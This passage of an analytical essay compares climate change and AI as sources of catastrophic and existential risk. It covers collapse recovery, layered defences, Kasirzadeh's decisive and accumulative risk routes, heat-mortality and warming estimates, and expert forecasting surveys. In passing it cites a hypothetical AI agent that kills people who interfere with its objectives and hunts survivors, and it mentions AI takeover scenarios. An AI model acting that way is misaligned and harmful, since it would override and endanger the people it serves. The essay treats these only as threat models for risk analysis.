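On these figures, u is at most about 3 percent. B's existential risk would then be no more than 0.3 percent even if a billion deaths always caused a collapse, and A's would be more than three times as high. But the calculation assumes that survivors will succeed if they have enough time. It leaves out the possibility that would make u large, a barrier that stops them for good.

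Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years under good conditions: 2,000 to reach settled farming, 2,500 more to reach a society like medieval England, and 500 to industrialise. At Rodriguez's rate, the chance of natural extinction would be only 1 percent even over Jehn's upper figure of 8,500 years. However, Jehn's total adds up typical times from different societies, because no single society went through all the stages in that way. He thinks people would probably recover to a pre-industrial level unless the collapse badly damaged the planet, but he is unsure whether they would industrialise again.

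His doubt comes partly from history. People developed farming independently in several regions, but industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, which would mean the conditions are fairly common. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention, and one case can't settle which view is right. In Rodriguez's draft, the wait between farming and industry averages 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky, with a range that reaches 280,000. Surviving knowledge should shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much.

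Depleted resources are another possible barrier. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise if accessible coal ran out. Metals may be less of a problem because, as Jehn points out, earlier generations have refined them and survivors could melt down scrap from the ruins. But a coal shortage would matter only if people had lost the ability to use other energy sources, so it is relevant to the deepest collapses and much less so to a catastrophe that killed a billion people but left most industry running.

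A lasting change in climate would be harder to recover from. Farming began in several places at around the same time, soon after the last glacial period ended, and the leading explanation is that it needed a stable, mild climate. When Rodriguez published her draft, she said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, and that extreme warming was probably the biggest reason. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and if farming became much harder, humanity could stagnate for millennia. Some physical changes would continue even if emissions stopped. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* lists the long-term loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets among the self-sustaining changes likely at 1.5 to 2 degrees. This doesn't show that farming would fail worldwide, but q could be higher for a billion deaths from warming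 than for a billion from a pandemic, because survivors of the warming would still be living with its cause.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, said in a comment on A Happier World's script that he thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. A society that regained all its technology under a lasting tyranny would count as recovered in Jehn's timetable, but might still have suffered a permanent loss on a measure like MacAskill and Assadi's.

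The evidence seems to support a q below 10 percent for a catastrophe that kills a billion people but leaves infrastructure and climate largely intact. The evidence for a low q is much weaker for extreme warming. B's existential risk is proportional to q, so an analyst who is unsure of q can use the average. An analyst who sees an 80 percent chance that q is 1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 50 percent would have an average of 10.8 percent and would rank B above A. A fairly small chance of a barrier that would stop recovery about half the time can therefore reverse the ranking.

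### Three layers of defence

The chance of recovery is one of three factors in a model of extinction risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, either at once or because survivors never recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

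p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. In hazard B, c × g is the 10 percent chance of a billion deaths, and e does the same work as q.

A risk is most dangerous when none of the three factors is small. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. Such an agent could look for survivors and anticipate their plans, so e might be close to 1. An asteroid would not look for survivors, but it does its damage at once, so g is close to 1 and spending money on a response would achieve little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting and deflecting asteroids, and securing food supplies in case one hits.

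Because the factors multiply, the proportion by which each one falls matters more than the number of percentage points. Suppose c is 90 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 2 percent, so that p is 0.9 percent. Lowering c by ten points, to 80 percent, reduces p to 0.8 percent. Lowering e by one point, to 1 percent, halves p to 0.45 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money.

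Diminishing returns favor spreading a budget across layers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first billion dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, the second cuts what remains by a quarter, and the third by an eighth. Spending three billion dollars on one layer would leave 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875, or about 33 percent, of the original risk, while spending one billion on each of three layers would leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

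With a small budget, it can be better to fund only one layer. If a second billion dollars for prevention would still cut c by 30 percent, while a first billion for either of the other layers would cut its factor by only 20 percent, a funder with two billion dollars should spend it all on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that defending all three layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

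The paper's model leaves out the effects of one layer on another. For instance, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment. The paper also doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks, and it leaves open how likely it is that civilisation would fail to recover, although the value of protecting the third layer depends on that likelihood.

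The third layer would matter less under a graded measure. Halving q would halve B's existential risk, but the disaster would still kill a billion people. Preventing the disaster would lower B's risk on both measures.

### Disasters that weaken the defences

A harm that could not itself cause extinction can also raise existential risk, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a harm a risk factor. A regional war that never spreads, for example, could stop governments from cooperating against a pandemic or a dangerous technology. Two catastrophes in quick succession might also cause harm that neither could cause alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller-scale example, the deadliest accident in aviation history. After a terrorist attack closed one airport, diverted planes crowded another so much that aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two of them collided.

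The size of such an effect is easy to state and hard to measure. Suppose hazard B's billion deaths would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to r. The extra existential risk from B is then

0.10 × (r − 0.01),

which reaches 1 percentage point, the same as hazard A's whole risk, when r is 11 percent. A milder harm that is certain to happen can matter as much. If ordinary climate stress raised the risk from AI by half a percentage point, from 1 percent to 1.5, it would add as much existential risk as a q of 5 percent does for hazard B.

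Some links in these chains have more support than others. *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, by Richards, Lupton and Allwood, reviews published research and diagrams how climate change could lead through food insecurity to the collapse of societies. According to Beard and Hobson, it describes cascades that could occur because people designed their institutions around the present climate. Such a diagram shows how one thing may affect another, and it can include feedback, as when hunger causes unrest that disrupts the next harvest. But good evidence that drought causes food shortages does not establish how likely a shortage is to bring down a state, let alone every state at once.

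The link from climate stress to reckless AI development is more speculative. Governments facing shortages or war might distrust one another, race to build military AI, and skip safety tests that would slow them down. That chain is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence. Economic trouble could also slow AI development by leaving fewer chips and less electricity for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that researchers should look for risk factors, but they do not estimate how much any of them raises the chance of extinction.

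ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause human extinction. But he argues that a civilisation that dealt with them well would have more resources, better institutions and more practice at cooperating when a real extinction threat arrived. If so, someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has a reason to work on climate change. The strength of that reason depends on how much dealing well with one threat helps with later ones, which nobody has measured.

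Risk factors also make it hard to divide the total risk among hazards. If climate stress and careless AI development together caused a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone, preventing either would have averted it. An analyst could fairly count the whole loss under both AI and climate change, but adding the two figures would count it twice. A list that attributed the catastrophe only to AI, as the final cause, would make climate change look safer than it is.

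### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

AI could also do its damage through many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the decisive route, a very capable AI causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative route, a series of lesser disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. That shock might be modest and need not come from AI.

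Kasirzadeh describes the second route in four stages. First, a fault occurs locally, for example in one AI system. The fault spreads to other systems that depend on the first one. Feedback then makes the damage worse, as when several systems build on the same false information. Eventually the whole network passes a tipping point and changes abruptly. Researchers have seen parts of this process in financial markets, where a single trading error can set off a chain of automated responses, and in electricity grids, where the failure of one power station can spread.

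She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and trust in institutions has worn away. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The thought experiment shows how these problems could combine, but gives no indication of how likely that is.

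A hypothetical example shows why accumulated lesser harms would matter. Suppose a serious shock strikes in 2 percent of years. If society is in good condition, one shock in 200 causes permanent collapse, so the risk is 0.01 percent a year and about 1 percent over a century. If lesser harms have weakened society so that one shock in ten causes permanent collapse, the risk is 0.2 percent a year and about 18 percent over a century. The risk rises even though shocks are no more frequent and none of the lesser harms would have crossed an extinction threshold.

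A threshold measure can include collapse caused by a combination of smaller harms, since it covers every path to the final loss. In practice, though, analysts usually estimate one hazard at a time, so a fraud, a blackout and a rigged election each score zero. A graded measure would count the direct damage from each, but simply adding up those losses would also leave out their combined effect on the chance of collapse.

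Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to greenhouse gases, where each emission does little but the total changes the climate. One objection is that slow harms give people time to act, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue about risks that grow in many steps. But they note that this advantage disappears if the danger is hard to recognise or prevents cooperation. Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040 has both problems, because people can't agree on what is true and no longer trust one another.

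Some historical evidence counts against the idea that repeated shocks wear a society down. Jehn describes a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to trace population declines over the past 30,000 years. Most recoveries took between 100 and 500 years, and societies that had declined more often tended to recover faster. But the records come from prehistoric populations without power grids or AI systems, and they concern the speed of recovery, not the chance that the next shock will cause a collapse. Jehn concludes that modern civilisation might take longer to recover from its first global collapse because it has had little practice.

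## Climate risk at each level of loss

Climate change already kills people every year, so researchers can use death records to estimate the risk of small losses. For larger losses they have to model a hotter world that nobody has lived in, and for extinction they rely on personal judgement.

### Deaths each year

Heat is the best-measured cause. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026). It attributes 68 percent of these deaths, about 369,900 a year, to human-caused climate change. In 2023, the worst year so far, heat killed 710,000 people, and climate change accounted for 71.5 percent of these deaths, about 508,000. That year's total was higher than the toll from malaria or HIV, according to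 The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a ‘global health emergency’ and the harms are accelerating* (2026).

These figures are model estimates because death certificates rarely mention heat. Most victims die of conditions such as heart failure, so researchers estimate the toll from how much deaths rise on hot days. They then subtract the heat deaths that would have happened without climate change, as Ollie Jay, one of the researchers, explains in Arab News' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’*. The first step is uncertain where governments keep poor death records, and the second depends on simulating a cooler world. Better methods and fuller records allowed the Countdown to publish its first global total in 2025, according to NDTV's *Heat-Related Deaths Around The World Top Half A Million A Year*.

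Climate change caused about three million heat deaths in eight years. Heat killed 540,800 people a year, or 4.3 million over the eight years, and 68 percent of those deaths were due to climate change. Arab News quotes the Countdown's director as saying that heat killed three million people in that time and that climate change caused 68 percent of those deaths. That applies the 68 percent twice and would lower the number of deaths due to climate change to about two million.

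Other research groups using different methods get similar totals, according to SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data*, so the order of magnitude is probably right. The exact figures are less certain. The Countdown's 2025 edition gave 546,000 deaths a year for 2012 to 2021, slightly more than the 2026 edition gives for a later and hotter period, so the researchers have probably revised their data or method. Figures for Europe also vary. PIK's *New Lancet Europe report shows increase in heat‑attributable deaths* (2026) gives an estimate of 62,000 deaths for 2024. For the summer of 2026, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a figure of more than 50,000 deaths, while Breakthrough Journal gives somewhat over 30,000 excess deaths from heat.

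Heat deaths have risen by 63 percent since the 1990s, mostly because the population has grown. Heat deaths per person have risen by a little over 20 percent.

Warming also kills in other ways. In 2014 the World Health Organization projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. People still quote this figure, which is also modelled, but its heat estimate was only 38,000 deaths and covered only older people. The Countdown's current estimate of heat deaths due to climate change is almost ten times as high. NDTV reports that wildfire smoke killed more than 150,000 people in 2024, though some of those fires would have burned without climate change.

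Air pollution from fossil fuels kills far more people, 2.73 million a year by the Countdown's estimate. These deaths would occur even if carbon dioxide did not warm the planet, so they don't count as losses from climate change. Closing coal plants would still prevent many of them, which is a reason to do it whatever one thinks about climate risk.

### Deaths over the century

If climate change kept causing 369,900 heat deaths a year until 2100, the total would be about 27 million, or 0.33 percent of today's population. At the 2023 rate, it would be 38 million. The actual rate will change. Higher temperatures and aging populations will raise it, while more air conditioning will lower it. Milder winters will also prevent some deaths from cold.

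Daniel Bressler's influential 2021 paper, *The mortality cost of carbon*, added deaths to DICE, a standard economic model of climate change, and projected 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100, with the yearly toll reaching 4.6 million by the end. Bressler also estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. His low estimate was below zero, meaning that emissions would save lives on balance, and his high estimate was three times the central one. The model mostly covered deaths from temperature and left out wars, floods and failed harvests.

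The 83 million figure is out of date mainly because it assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, well above current projections. Later research has also looked more closely at adaptation. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries and found that heat does less harm where incomes are higher and where people are used to it. They expect cold places to benefit and poor, hot places to suffer most. The total for the century therefore depends on how much the planet warms and how quickly poor countries get richer. A toll in the tens of millions looks reasonable for heat, but I would not put much weight on any particular number in that range.

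### How much warming to expect

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times. The table shows projections of warming by 2100 from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies. The UNEP figures come from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker (range) |
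|---|---|---|
| Present policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (2.2 to 3.4) |
| Governments also meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1 to 3.2) |
| They also meet their longer-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C (1.7 to 2.6) |

Under present policies, the planet would keep warming after 2100, so a death toll that stops in that year leaves out part of the loss.

UNEP's projection of warming under present policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, partly because of changes in method, according to its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). In 2026 that projection stayed at 2.8°C, while the projection of warming if countries meet their pledges rose from between 2.3 and 2.5°C to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, one of the UNEP report's authors, attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN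 warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Emissions grew by an average of 0.8 percent a year from 2016, about half the earlier rate, and were almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

For very large losses, the upper end of the warming range matters more than the middle. Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news report on the UNEP findings, gives a 10 percent risk of more than 3.4°C. A blogger's *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives Halstead's slightly more optimistic estimates. He thought 2.7°C most likely under present policies, with a 1-in-20 chance of more than 3.5°C and a chance well below 1 percent of more than 6°C. If the possibilities follow a bell curve, his first two numbers imply roughly a 1-in-4 chance of more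 than 3°C and less than a 1 percent chance of more than 4°C. The curve depends on climate models, which may represent the planet's response to greenhouse gases incorrectly.

Scientists call this response climate sensitivity, and they define it as the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and then stayed constant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, puts it at about 3°C, with a 90 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 5°C. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the actuaries' report with the severity bands, argues that the true value may be near the top of that range.

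Their first reason is that satellites show the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has doubled in recent decades, a larger rise than most models produce. Second, some studies of the distant past suggest that temperatures responded strongly to carbon dioxide. Third, warming has sped up, from 0.18°C a decade to about 0.27°C a decade over the past ten years.

The parasol in the title is air pollution. Particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight and have offset about 0.5°C of the warming from greenhouse gases. Governments have been cleaning up this pollution. If the particles were offsetting more warming than scientists thought, greenhouse gases must also have caused more, and climate sensitivity is higher than scientists thought.

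The eventual warming is roughly

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where S is climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of greenhouse gases and C₀ is the concentration before industry. Trust and colleagues cite a concentration equivalent to 534 parts per million of carbon dioxide at the end of 2023, compared with 275 in 1750. That is 96 percent of a doubling. If concentrations stayed at the 2023 level for many centuries, the world would warm by about 1.9°C with a sensitivity of 2, by 2.9°C with a sensitivity of 3, and by 4.8°C with a sensitivity of 5. These are not forecasts, because the remaining pollution cancels some of the warming and concentrations would begin to fall if emissions stopped. But the same gases could cause two and a half times as much warming at one end of the IPCC's range as at the other.

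Trust and colleagues are inconsistent about how strong their evidence is. Their foreword describes a risk that climate sensitivity "might be" towards the top of the range, but later they claim strong evidence that it is. The foreword's weaker claim seems better supported. They concede that estimates from the distant past vary with how researchers treat slow changes such as melting ice, and that the recent acceleration may be partly temporary. They consider warming of more than 2°C before 2050 likely unless policies change, and more than 3°C by then possible but improbable.

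### Losses above a tenth of humanity

To kill 820 million people by 2100, climate change would have to cause about 11 million deaths a year from now on, thirty times as many as heat causes now. Even with over 4°C of warming, Bressler's model projected less than half that rate. A loss on this scale would almost certainly require something besides heat, such as worldwide famine or war.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for more research on catastrophic climate outcomes. According to Baum's *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), they define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 25 percent of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They found that climate change could cause such a catastrophe, but stressed how uncertain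 this was. They were probably right that the subject is neglected. Baum cites 2021 work by Jehn and others showing that hotter scenarios receive less research than their probability would justify. This gap is serious if the chance of passing 3°C is around one in four.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie disagreed in a published reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), arguing that researchers had already paid too much attention to extreme scenarios, especially ones with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints could be correct, because a study can project maize yields in 2090 under very high emissions without examining whether the lost maize would bring down a government or starve a hundred million people. Neither complaint gives a probability of losing a tenth of humanity.

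The actuaries give figures for economic collapse at high temperatures, but they assumed the collapse rather than modelling it. Insurers use a method called reverse stress testing, in which they ask what would ruin the company and then work backwards to events that could do it. Trust and colleagues apply this method to the whole world. For some of their curves, they assume that people cannot adapt beyond 4 or 5°C, so the curves show the world losing 100 percent of its economic output at those temperatures. They suggest that one could instead assume a loss of 80 or 90 percent, which would leave a "much-reduced human population", but they don't estimate how many people would die. The curves are useful for planning against ruin, but they aren't evidence that 4°C would cause it, because the actuaries assumed that it would.

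Halstead reads the research on farming differently and concludes that total food production and food per person will very probably both be higher at 4°C of warming than they are today. Crop yields have been rising for decades, and he expects warming to slow the rise without reversing it. He accepts that several major crops may fail in the same year more often. The two positions cannot both be right, since a world with no economic output could not grow more food than ours. Halstead has better evidence on ordinary harvests, because he draws on crop models and past yields. Those models are much less informative about what happens when several exporting countries ban food exports at once, or when a war closes ports. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would probably involve disruptions like these.

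Other writers have judged the danger by temperature. The environmental writer Mark Lynas thinks food shortages are the most likely trigger of large-scale collapse at 3°C of warming and that a global collapse is probable at 4°C. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call anything above 6°C an indisputable global catastrophe. Baum quotes all three. These are informed guesses by individuals and are not based on a survey of experts.

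In at least one model, deaths reach the billions. Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality in a runaway global warming scenario*, simulated warming of 8 to 12°C and projected about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100. They built on World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. One objection is that the simulation holds cropland fixed, so farmers cannot move into Canada or Siberia as the tropics become too hot. Allowing them to move would lower the toll, but it is hard to know how much, since the newly warm land may have poor soil or unsuitable rainfall. Halstead thinks farming would survive even 9.5°C of warming, about what he expects from burning all the world's fossil fuels.

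The temperature is a bigger problem for using the 6 billion figure in a ranking, because the simulation doesn't estimate how likely such extreme warming is. Halstead puts the chance of even 6°C by 2100 well below 1 percent under present policies. If the chance of 8°C were one in 10,000, the simulated famine would add 600,000 expected deaths, which is less than two years of heat deaths at the present rate.

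A rough calculation shows what a useful estimate would have to settle. Suppose there is a 27 percent chance of more than 3°C by 2100, and let d be the chance that such warming kills 820 million people. The probability of a global catastrophe is then 0.27 × d, and the expected deaths from it are

0.27 × d × 820 million.

If d is 1 percent, the expected toll is about 2.2 million, far below the 27 million deaths from heat at its present rate. The two are equal when d is about 12 percent. If d is well below that, ordinary heat should account for most of climate change's score on a graded measure, at least if the disaster kills no more than 820 million people. Catastrophes should account for most of it if Lynas is right about food. Nobody has measured d, and the studies of crops and conflict together do not yet give an estimate of it.

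### Extinction

Halstead's best guess is that the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure for climate change is also 1 in 1,000. Halstead's report is hundreds of pages long and was reviewed by 19 experts, but his estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model. The estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so his figure for extinction alone can't be higher.

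He has several reasons for thinking the risk so small. The Earth has been much hotter before, usually without mass extinction. Farming seems able to survive any warming he considers plausible. Ecosystem collapse would threaten food only if local losses led to global extinctions, those extinctions led to a general collapse, and that collapse made harvests fail, and he doubts each step. He also thinks most tipping points are too weak to cause runaway warming. Thawing permafrost, for example, would add about 0.1°C at most. He worries more about changes in cloud cover, which could in principle contribute to warming of around 13°C, but he considers that extremely unlikely.

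The argument from past climates is the weakest of these. In one warm period he cites, about 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Even at the fastest, that is 0.17°C a century, while the planet is now warming at 2.7°C a century. Civilisation also depends on wheat fields and ports, which did not exist then. The geological record is therefore much better evidence that some mammals could survive than that civilisation could.

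Climate change could do great harm even if Halstead's low figure for existential risk is correct. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives 5 million extra deaths a year as a near-worst case from heat, but it describes the study behind that figure as finding a 1 percent rise in global deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a 1 percent rise would be only about 600,000 deaths a year. On either figure, heat would probably kill more people in expectation than extinction would. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, and a 1-in-1,000 chance to 8.2 million.

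An analyst who is unsure which of Halstead's figures to believe can average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, as with the chance of recovery. A 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000 give an average of about 1 in 9,000, roughly eleven times Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000.

Baum's argument centres on uncertainty. He thinks earlier writers understated the case for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk because they treated doubt about the danger as a reason to exclude it. In his account, an event is a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance that its severity exceeds the threshold, and a nontrivial one if that chance is above some minimum. Greater uncertainty usually widens the range of possible losses, so more of them fall beyond the threshold.

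Suppose an analyst's middle estimate is that climate change will kill 0.5 percent of the world's population, and suppose the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the analyst is 68 percent confident that the estimate is right to within a factor of 2.7, the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning a loss of at least 10 percent, is about 0.14 percent. If the analyst is 68 percent confident only to within a factor of 4.5, the chance is about 2.3 percent. The greater uncertainty makes a global catastrophe about seventeen times as likely, even though the middle estimate is the same.

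Baum also criticises Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Ord considers 20°C of warming and finds it hard to see how heat stress could destroy humanity's long-term potential, since people could survive on some coasts and high ground. Baum replies that people might fail to survive even if survival is possible. For instance, the cooler regions might not grow enough food. In Baum's reading, Ord's definition excludes any disaster that leaves the slightest chance of recovery, which would make almost nothing existential. This reading seems too literal, because Ord gives probabilities for these catastrophes and presumably means to include cases where people could have recovered but did not. Baum's point about survival is still a good one, and it also applies to Halstead. Showing that farming is physically possible at 9.5°C does not show that a society at war over food would manage it.

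Halstead and Baum disagree less than they seem to. Halstead estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Baum's conclusion also covers much smaller disasters, including those that kill 10 or 25 percent of humanity. Baum uses "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" interchangeably, which hides the difference. If climate change had a 1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects, both would be right. They would disagree about the evidence only if Baum put the existential risk well above Halstead's figure, and he does not estimate it. He does say that two global catastrophic risks can differ greatly in size.

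## AI risk at each level of loss, and the two compared

The best figures on climate change are for deaths that have already occurred, while the chance that it causes a global catastrophe is largely guesswork. Researchers have asked many times for estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but there is no agreed count of the people it has killed so far.

### Deaths so far

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Its examples include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and lending, and leaks of personal data. Because each incident counts once, whether it is a fatal crash, a privacy leak or a near miss, the total cannot be converted into a number of deaths.

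A high guess at the number of deaths from AI is still enough for a comparison with climate change. If 1,000 incidents had killed ten people each, which is surely far too many, AI would have caused 10,000 deaths, about as many as heat due to climate change causes in ten days.

A proper count would also have to settle which deaths AI caused. As with heat, researchers would have to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway. For self-driving cars, those are the deaths human drivers would have caused, and the result could be negative. Weapons raise a different problem because an autonomous drone that kills its target has worked as intended, so it is unclear whether the death belongs in a record of things going wrong.

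### Disasters in the next few decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Fifty deaths is a very low threshold, since heat due to climate change kills that many people about every 70 minutes.

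Another survey used a much higher threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The top level on the severity scale, "catastrophic", means, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they put it above 5 percent for every risk.

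These numbers are hard to reconcile with the institute's survey, in which both groups thought that the smaller event, if it happened at all, had a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by the experts' 62 percent gives about 16 percent for an event that might kill only 50 people. Saeri's experts gave one of their 24 risks, on its own, a higher chance than that of reaching the top level. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 71 percent.

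The risks overlap, though, and a loss of $100 billion is enough to qualify in both surveys. Saeri's scale also treats some harms that need not kill anyone as catastrophic, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, and an expert may well have had one of those in mind. The 21.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers, which gives a few very high estimates more influence than they would have on a median. They describe the results as expert beliefs and warn that the deaths, dollars and other harms at each level may not be equally bad.

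### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. It is useful here because the same people forecast both catastrophe and extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any fall in population below 5,000.

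Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, give these medians for AI:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

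The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind in months of argument, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that movement has worried about AI for years.

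Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, so the institute scored long-range answers by how well each person predicted what the other forecasters would say. The best scorers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. This could mean that better judges see less danger or, as Hadshar and the institute acknowledge, that superforecasters are a small social group who already know one another's opinions.

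The forecasts are also old, since participants last changed them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The low original figures therefore came partly from doubt that such AI would arrive early enough to cause extinction by 2100.

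### Newer forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers, but usually for a broader outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gave randomly chosen respondents different versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median in 2023 was 5 or 10 percent for every version. The tournament's 3 percent excludes a takeover that leaves people alive, so the survey's higher figures do not show that the researchers were more worried about extinction itself.

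The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, almost 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. Informed groups are unlikely to differ this much on how much the world will warm.

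In the 2026 survey, experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Their forecasts depend on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. The chances of one by 2030 were 0.08 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

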